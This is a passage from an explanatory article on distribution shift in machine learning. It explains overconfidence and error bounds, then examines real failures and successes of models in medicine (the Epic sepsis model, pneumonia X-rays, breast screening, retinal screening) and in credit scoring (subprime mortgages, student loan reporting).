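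The models' confidence can be underspecified as well. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies they compared had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The details are uncertain because only 287 images came from that camera, but good calibration on familiar cameras evidently didn't determine how the models would behave on a new one.

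In the original marker example, giving up the shortcut lowers test accuracy by 15 points, but under pure underspecification it doesn't lower accuracy at all. D'Amour and colleagues found a hint of the latter in a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. The model relied partly on the time of day, yet a version trained without the timestamps did just as well on ordinary test data.

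### Why confidence survives far from the data

A neural network classifier usually computes a score f for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r), summed over all classes r

These probabilities always add up to 1, so the network must divide all the probability among the classes it knows. A cat-and-dog classifier cannot answer "neither". The least confident answer it can give is 50% for each, and a picture of something else produces that answer only if the two scores happen to be equal.

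The scores depend on features that helped tell the training classes apart, and an unfamiliar object may well share some of them. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had never required it to distinguish the two.

Even a perfect classifier can be very confident about a strange input, because p(y|x) takes x as given, however unlikely x was. Suppose the measurements for two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and +1. The log-odds in favour of the upper class are then 2x. At x = 1, a typical value for that class, the confidence is 88%. At x = 10, nine standard deviations from the centre of the nearer curve, the probability of the lower class is only about two in a billion. This is correct if the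 bell curves really extend that far, but the formula gives the same answer if the reading of 10 came from a broken sensor, in which case the confidence is unjustified.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network behaves in much the same way. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input.

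Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every class's score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening, and softmax turns that gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that rules out two classes having identical weights in the region. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but here the confidence still approaches 100%, only more slowly.

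The theorem relies on multiplying an input indefinitely, which isn't possible with images because pixel values have a maximum. It also doesn't cover networks with components that are not piecewise linear, such as the normalization layers in most language models. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on images directly, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Its average confidence was 94.9% on test pictures from the same set, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs but still far too high, since none of the ten classes was right for a house number or for noise. A network trained on handwritten digits was less confident about noise, at 46.3%, so the size of the problem varies.

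Other types of model extrapolate differently. A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance to known examples, whose influence fades as the distance grows. Hein and colleagues show that the network's probabilities approach an even split among the classes far from the data. Decision trees, which many lenders use, give constant predictions beyond the edge of the data. A tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and makes the same prediction for every case in a group. Suppose a tree's top income group is "over $150,000", and 2% of the borrowers in it defaulted. An applicant with an income of $50 million will also get a predicted risk of 2%, even if nobody in the training data earned more than $300,000. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so their predictions and confidence also stay constant however far an input lies beyond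 the data.

### A bound on the error, and why it rarely gives a usable number

Can mathematics at least limit how bad the error will be? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for classifiers that choose between two classes. Let S be the source distribution, from which the training data comes, and T the target distribution, where the model is used. For every model h in a family H:

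ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the model's error rates on the target and the source. The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on disagreements between models in the family H. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½ d is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs. λ is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both.

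The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ:

- The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
- By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree on the source.
- The rate at which they disagree on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

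For the marker example, let H contain every rule that uses the two features. The classifier that follows the marker has a source error of 5%. The sign and the marker disagree in 23% of training cases and 50% of cases in use, and no other pair of rules produces a larger gap, so ½ d is 27%. The best single rule for both settings is to follow the sign, which has an error of 20% in each, so λ is 20% + 20% = 40%. The bound is 5% + 27% + 40% = 72%. The true error is 50%, so the bound holds, but it is uninformative here because it is higher than the 50% error of random guessing.

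The developer can't calculate the 72%, because λ depends on target labels that nobody has yet. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes λ as "widely recognized as loose and non-estimable". Leaving λ out isn't safe, because the effect of concept shift appears there, as *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. That paper, on adapting robot models to new sites, uses the bound only as a "structural analogy".

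Estimating d needs no labels but is also difficult. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that it amounts to training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the new images come from a different camera, a flexible network may separate the two sets perfectly using some trace of the camera that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The divergence then reaches its maximum and the bound exceeds 100%. A simpler family of models would reduce d, but it might contain no model that does well on both source and target data, which would increase λ.

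Estimating d from a finite sample adds a further allowance to the bound. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, it is

4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln 40) / m)

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. For linear classifiers with a constant term, v is one more than the number of features. With 999 features and a million inputs from each distribution, the allowance alone is 68 percentage points.

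Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, tested the bound, without λ, on real shifts between sets of digit images. Its estimates of the error rate were off by 45 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The researchers' own method, which compares the model with others adapted to the new data, was off by 7.3 points. On photographs of objects, the bound was off by 28 points, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the true error rates, so it could still show which shifts were worse.

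Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get much tighter bounds by considering one particular model instead of the worst pair in the family. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Their bound is the source error plus the rise in disagreement from source to target. It is valid if the first model's error rises no more than its disagreement with the critic does, apart from a small allowance for sampling. This held in nearly all of their tests on image datasets.

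It would fail in the marker example. The best critic follows the sign, so disagreement rises by 27 points and the bound is 5% + 27% = 32%, but the true error is 50%. No method could fix this using unlabelled data alone. In the new hospital, each of the four combinations of sign and marker occurs in a quarter of cases. These proportions would be the same if the sign had become worthless and the marker were still right 95% of the time, but then the model's error would be 5%. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that no bound on the error is possible without assumptions. Theorists are still refining the result, for instance in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), but they can't avoid making assumptions about the missing labels.

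### Why many shifts do no harm

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is pessimistic because it covers the worst case, and most shifts are not the worst case for the model in use. A shift can change a model's output only if it affects something the model responds to. In the marker example, a classifier that used only the sign would be unaffected, even though the inputs changed considerably. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that relying on some features makes a neural network insensitive to others. A shift can even raise accuracy if it brings more of the cases the model usually gets right.

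In a linear model whose score is the weighted sum w · x, moving every input by δ changes the score by w · δ. This change is zero if δ affects only features with zero weight, or if the weighted changes cancel out. When a model has many features, shifts in most directions change the score relatively little. With 1,000 features, a shift in a random direction typically changes the score by about 3% (1/√1000) as much as a shift of the same size in the worst direction.

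The type of change matters as well as its size. D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of ResNet-50 on images altered in several ways, each at the benchmark's highest severity. Changing the brightness reduced average accuracy from 75.9% to 60.7%, while changing the contrast reduced it to 9.1%.

They also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically and showed that a shift can harm one network but not another, even when the two differ only in their random initial weights and have the same error on ordinary test data. A small shift chosen to exploit the first network's weights roughly triples its error but hardly changes the second's. This is a worst case for the first network, because real shifts are not usually chosen to exploit a particular model.

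## What has distribution shift done to medical decisions?

Most shifts do little harm to a given model, but medicine has some well-documented exceptions. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies in which researchers tested deep learning algorithms for reading medical images on data from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. The drop was often small, but 42 algorithms (49%) lost at least 0.05 on performance measures that run from 0 to 1, such as AUROC, including 21 (24%) that lost at least 0.10.

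More recent results are in the same range. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which changing the scanner manufacturer or imaging protocol lowered models' AUROC by an average of 0.05. Shift can also occur within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

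What such a loss does to patients depends on how a hospital uses the model's output.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme, organ-damaging reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model, a logistic regression, on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

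Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, they got 0.63 (summarized in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 181, of which 22 were sepsis cases, so it missed 44 cases and produced 159 false alarms.

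Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official surveillance criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. This change of definition is a concept shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the accuracy and warning time of a locally trained model varied substantially with the definition.

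The more damaging possibility was that the model had learned to recognize doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which a patient usually gets only after someone suspects an infection. A later study, which University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes, examined the scores of 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis:

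| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

A blood culture tests for infection in the blood, so the bottom row covers the period when a warning would be most useful. The model did little better than chance in that period. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any model has less information before symptoms appear. However, the pattern is consistent with the model relying on a shortcut. Treatment orders predict sepsis very well in the records, but they are missing when the doctor needs help.

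In tests at other hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Pure label shift would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very ill people.

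Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Its alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within Epic's recommended six-hour window, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. They attribute the poor results partly to differences in the patient population, which was mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than average. This is plausible, but they did not report the model's accuracy separately for each group, and they used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's.

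Epic disputed the original Michigan study, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also pointed out that the model would have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, as TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reports. The low threshold could partly explain the number of false alarms, but not the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the hospital would have had to deal with alerts in 38 hospitalizations for each of them.

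### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, based on decision trees and tuned on each hospital's own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

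It also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Predicting early therefore does not by itself explain the steep fall in the 2024 study, though the two studies measured the fall slightly differently.

The hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. For each alert that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts.

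The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded from these figures patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Every site had tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it would perform at a hospital that hadn't. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

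### Pneumonia, or the hospital that took the X-ray

A model for reading X-rays can learn shortcuts that people would not notice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana University as an outside test. Of the 158,323 images in total, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

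A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even for Mount Sinai and NIH, because the AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone.

The combined figure was higher because knowing the hospital is enough to rank most pairs of patients. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without, the model ranks them correctly in 73% of pairs (0.91 × 0.80), and in another 25% both images come from the same hospital, which counts as half:

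AUROC ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues built this trivial model, and it scored 0.861.

They also trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Removing the marker would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without error. The two used different manufacturers' machines and had different rates of pneumonia, so a model trained for a single hospital could still use where an image was taken to predict pneumonia.

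To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. When the rates were equal, the AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. As in the marker example from the previous section, a developer who looked only at the internal test would have picked the model that did worse on Indiana.

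The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were also broader, since they included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. No clinic used these networks, so no patients were harmed.

Testing at other hospitals would not catch every shortcut, either. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube that shows on the X-ray. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at every hospital that uses this treatment, but it would miss the condition in untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. The old Epic model's apparent reliance on doctors' orders is a similar problem.

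### A software update in Scottish breast screening

Mia, a commercial AI system for breast screening made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each set of mammograms a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers in the Scottish region of Grampian evaluated it on mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, however, it would have recommended recalling 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

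The company then calculated a threshold for the site from some of the local data. With this threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it. Nobody had changed Mia, and the first human reader was about as accurate after the upgrade as before.

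This is a clear case of covariate shift. The upgrade changed how the images looked to Mia, but people could still read them, so the evidence of cancer was still there. The remedy was a threshold of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. The following results are for the 45,444 screenings that the company had not used to set the thresholds:

| | Recall rate | Share of screen-detected cancers recalled |
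|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Mia, separate thresholds for each software version | 13.0% | 91.4% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% |

The evaluation used old images, so Mia's errors affected nobody's care. If Mia had been making the decisions alone in live use, it would have sent almost half of the women for further tests at the original threshold, and only 1.4% of those recalled would have had a cancer that screening had found.

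The case also shows a limit of the review by Yu and colleagues, because an algorithm can keep nearly all of its AUROC at a new hospital and still be unusable there until someone resets the threshold.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and photographs of the back of the eye can reveal the damage in time to treat it. Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine all its diabetic patients promptly. Google had developed a system that graded such photographs about as well as specialists, and it began trying it in Thai clinics in late 2018. Google researchers visited 11 of the clinics to observe the work and interview nurses (Beede and colleagues, 2020).

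Google designed the system to reject images too poor to grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses had to photograph large numbers of patients quickly. These conditions caused a covariate shift towards darker and blurrier images. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves.

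Withholding a result when an input is unfamiliar is burdensome for patients in this study, although it is usually the safe choice for a model. The study's rules required anyone with an ungradable image to see a specialist at another hospital, so a person with healthy eyes could face a long journey and lose a day's pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of this. Slow internet connections added delays, and a two-hour outage at one clinic cut the number of people screened that day from 200 to 100.

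Google later changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images before anyone had to travel. Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked and did not measure whether the system saved anyone's sight or caused anyone to lose it.

### Where performance held

The Thai system did well in a larger test. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) used it in nine primary care clinics, with specialists checking its decisions, and analyzed the results for 7,651 patients. It detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and had almost the same false alarm rate.

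Breast screening offers the most evidence of success. Sharma and Ng (2023), in a study involving Mia's manufacturer, concluded that Mia could act as an independent reader across several countries and makes of equipment. This is consistent with the Scottish results, because a model can work on many machines if someone sets its threshold properly for each one.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. The system identified 54.1% of the cancers that emerged in that time, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. It outperformed the reader most clearly on women attending for the first time.

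The researchers then ran the system silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the old images under a comparable definition of cancer. But the threshold had been set using images from around 2016, and by 2023 it produced many more recalls than human readers did. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Newer equipment probably contributed to the high rates. In the earlier data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged with a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged with an older one.

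Randomized trials come closer to showing a benefit for patients. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening supported by AI. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other, so AI support was at least not worse. But the screening programme had prepared carefully for the AI system, so the trial doesn't show how well the system would work after an unplanned change.

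### From a wrong score to a harmed patient

A missed alert harms a patient only if staff also miss the problem or act later than they would have with the alert. At Michigan, clinicians had already begun treating many of the patients whom the old Epic model missed. Missed alerts are more dangerous if staff have come to rely on the system and are reassured when no alert appears, but none of the Epic studies measured how often this happened.

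False alarms do harm less directly. Every unnecessary alert takes time from other patients, and clinicians who see mostly false alerts start to ignore them all. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts, but Wong and colleagues note that this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. In breast screening, a false alarm means further tests and days or weeks of worry.

Errors can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others. Derek Nguyen and colleagues at Duke University tested a commercial mammography system on women without cancer and found that false alarms were more common for Black women than for white women, and for women in their seventies than for those in their fifties. Nguyen told Healthcare in Europe that few demographically diverse databases exist for training such algorithms. But Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities in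 Google's system, although some groups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion. Wong and colleagues found that the new Epic model's accuracy in different groups varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each, and saw no clear sign that race, ethnicity, age or sex had a separate effect.

Nobody has measured how many patients distribution shift has harmed. Neither the Michigan and Houston evaluations of the old Epic model nor Wong and colleagues' evaluation of the new one assessed whether the model's errors changed patients' outcomes. The best evidence on outcomes favours the old model. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more days alive and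 out of hospital. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and involving pharmacists may have mattered as much as the score. Still, it shows that a mediocre model can help if staff respond to it well. An accurate model can also cause trouble, as it did in the Thai clinics.

### American rules on changes and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device, and puts most systems, including those for image recognition, in its moderate-risk class (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*). A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model to keep up with a shift may be such a change, so the manufacturer may have to choose between seeking a new clearance and leaving the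 model out of date.

In December 2022, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without returning for permission. A plan could, for example, allow a company to retrain a model for a new type of scanner, provided that the new version passes the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan still go through the ordinary process. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

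These plans cover changes to the AI, but in Scotland the mammography machines changed instead. Only monitoring would reveal such a shift. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but a gradual rise in false alarms may never produce a reportable event. The FDA can order further studies of particular devices after their release. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to include performance monitoring plans in their applications. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, including how to detect drift.

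Under a 2016 law, the device rules don't apply to certain programs that advise clinicians, provided that the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. It is largely up to the hospital to notice when an exempt program becomes less accurate.

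## What has distribution shift done to credit decisions?

Errors in credit models can go unnoticed for a long time. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, whereas a hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis. The lender also never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Lenders predict default by fitting a model to past loans. The inputs describe the borrower and the loan, and the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. Logistic regression is still the standard method, often presented as a points table called a scorecard, though more lenders now use machine learning methods such as boosted trees.

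Lenders need good calibration as well as good ranking, because they use the predicted probability to approve loans, set interest rates and decide how much money to keep in reserve. Suppose a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $9,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even at a default risk of 10%. A lender whose model predicts 6% expects to make $400 per loan, but if the true risk is 14%, it loses an average of $400, even if the model ranks borrowers perfectly.

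### Mortgages that lenders no longer kept

In the late 1990s, American lenders kept most of their subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit records. From 2001 they sold most of them to investors through securitization, which bundles loans into tradable securities. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this change helped cause the models that predicted defaults to fail.

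Their argument depends on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the down payment, is easy for an investor to verify. Soft information is what a loan officer might learn by talking to the applicant, such as that their job looks insecure. Collecting soft information takes time, but it is worthwhile for a lender that will bear the loss if the borrower defaults. An investor can't verify this information and won't pay extra for it, so a lender that expects to sell its loans has little reason to collect it.

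Suppose 100 applicants have identical hard information, but 20 of them have insecure jobs and a default risk of 40%, while the other 80 have a risk of 5%. A lender that interviews them and refuses the 20 will have a default rate of 5%. A lender that skips the interviews and approves everyone will have a rate of 12%. A model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict 5% for both. This is a concept shift caused by a variable missing from the data, as in the earlier example of houses with solar panels.

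Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6.1% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. For loans issued in 2006, the prediction was too low by 25.5 percentage points. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information matters most. They were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their job, income and assets. A similar model tested on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, had an average error of about zero.

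Interest rates also suggest that lenders stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's price) explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on these loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, can't account for all of the model's error. The model already predicted too few defaults for loans issued between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted it on more recent loans and included the later change in house prices, about half of the error remained.

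Kiefer and Mayock (2020) raise a more serious objection in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* They studied millions of mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models also failed after 2008, when the private securitization that Rajan and colleagues blame had almost disappeared. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2007 predicted 4.6 times as many defaults among 2015 loans as occurred.

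Even one year could make a large difference. A model fitted to 2006 purchase loans underpredicted defaults among 2007 loans by 37%. The default rate rose from 8.6% for the 2006 loans to 11.8% for the 2007 loans, so the model must have predicted about 7.4%. Its prediction was below the 2006 rate because the 2007 loans looked safer on the features it used. Assuming that the 2006 rate would continue would have been more accurate.

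Kiefer and Mayock then gave the models the actual path of local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance. The 2006 model still underpredicted 2007 defaults by 12%. Random forests, which can fit much more complicated relationships, usually did worse than logistic regression. Models did well when conditions were stable. One fitted to 2012 purchase loans had errors between −20% and +5% over the following four years.

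Securitization therefore can't be the general reason default models fail. It may still explain much of the early subprime error, since Kiefer and Mayock's data starts in 2004 and can't be used to test what happened in 2001.

A default rate can also fall while borrowers with the same characteristics become riskier. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, compared models fitted to mortgages from 2006 and 2010, using data from Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. The 2006 model predicted a rate of 2.4% for the 2010 borrowers, so it was too optimistic, although the fall in defaults alone might suggest that it had become too pessimistic.

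Lenders had become much stricter, so the low scorers who still got loans in 2010 were better risks in other ways. This covariate shift explains the fall from 6.36% to the predicted 2.4%. Lesnik and Schäfer attribute the remaining 0.37 points to concept shift. This error is much smaller than in the subprime studies. Both work at Stratyfy, which sells the kind of model they used to analyse the difference.

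### Missed payments that disappeared from credit files

In March 2020 the US government paused payments on federal student loans. The pause lasted 43 months, and for another year after it ended, missed payments did not appear on credit reports. They began appearing again in the first quarter of 2025.

Borrowers' credit scores rose during the student loan payment pause, partly because the government changed how it reported their loans. According to *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, the government marked delinquent loans as current in 2020, and the median score of borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default rose from 501 to 575 within a year. In late 2022 the government also marked defaulted loans as current, which raised those borrowers' median score by 44 points.

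By September 2024, after payments had resumed, borrowers were more than 30 days behind on 15.6% of student debt by value, slightly more than before the pandemic, but credit reports showed less than 1% as delinquent. In March 2025, the New York Fed's economists forecast that more than nine million borrowers' credit scores would drop significantly once delinquency reporting resumed.

In May they published the first results (Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025)). About 5.6 million borrowers had become newly delinquent on their credit reports in the first quarter:

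| Credit score at the end of 2024 | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| Above 720 | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million scores fell by over 100 points. The March forecast may still have been right, because it also covered smaller drops and allowed for delinquencies that would appear after the first quarter. Borrowers with the best scores lost the most points. Those below 620 lost fewer, and the drop affected them less because most lenders would already have refused them.

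Much of the change in the data came from how the government recorded missed payments, although behaviour also changed, if only because nobody had to pay during the pause. In credit reports alone, the problem appeared to vanish and then suddenly return. The share of student borrowers who were at least 90 days behind or in default was 14.4% in the first quarter of 2020 and 13.7% in the first quarter of 2025.

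This changes the default risk that a clean record indicates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers miss student loan payments, and that each of these 100 has a 30% chance of defaulting on a new car loan, compared with 5% for each of the other 900. If credit reports include the missed payments, a borrower with a clean record has a 5% risk. If the reports omit those payments, all 1,000 borrowers have clean records and their average risk is 7.5%. A model fitted before the pause would still predict 5%, so it would underestimate the risk even if no borrower behaved differently.

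The opposite problem occurs when the missing data returns. Records from 2021 to 2024 contain very few student loan delinquencies, so a model fitted to them could have learned little about what a delinquency implies about a borrower's risk. An older model would have learned from people who missed payments in ordinary times. Some people who missed payments in 2024 may not have realized that payments had resumed, in which case the older model would overestimate their risk.

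The New York Fed's posts measure changes in credit scores, but not whether the scores became worse at predicting default or how many loans lenders wrongly approved or refused as a result.

### A model that reacted too much

The mortgage models failed because they didn't respond to a change. Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, designed its system to respond quickly to change, but in 2025 the system may have responded too strongly.

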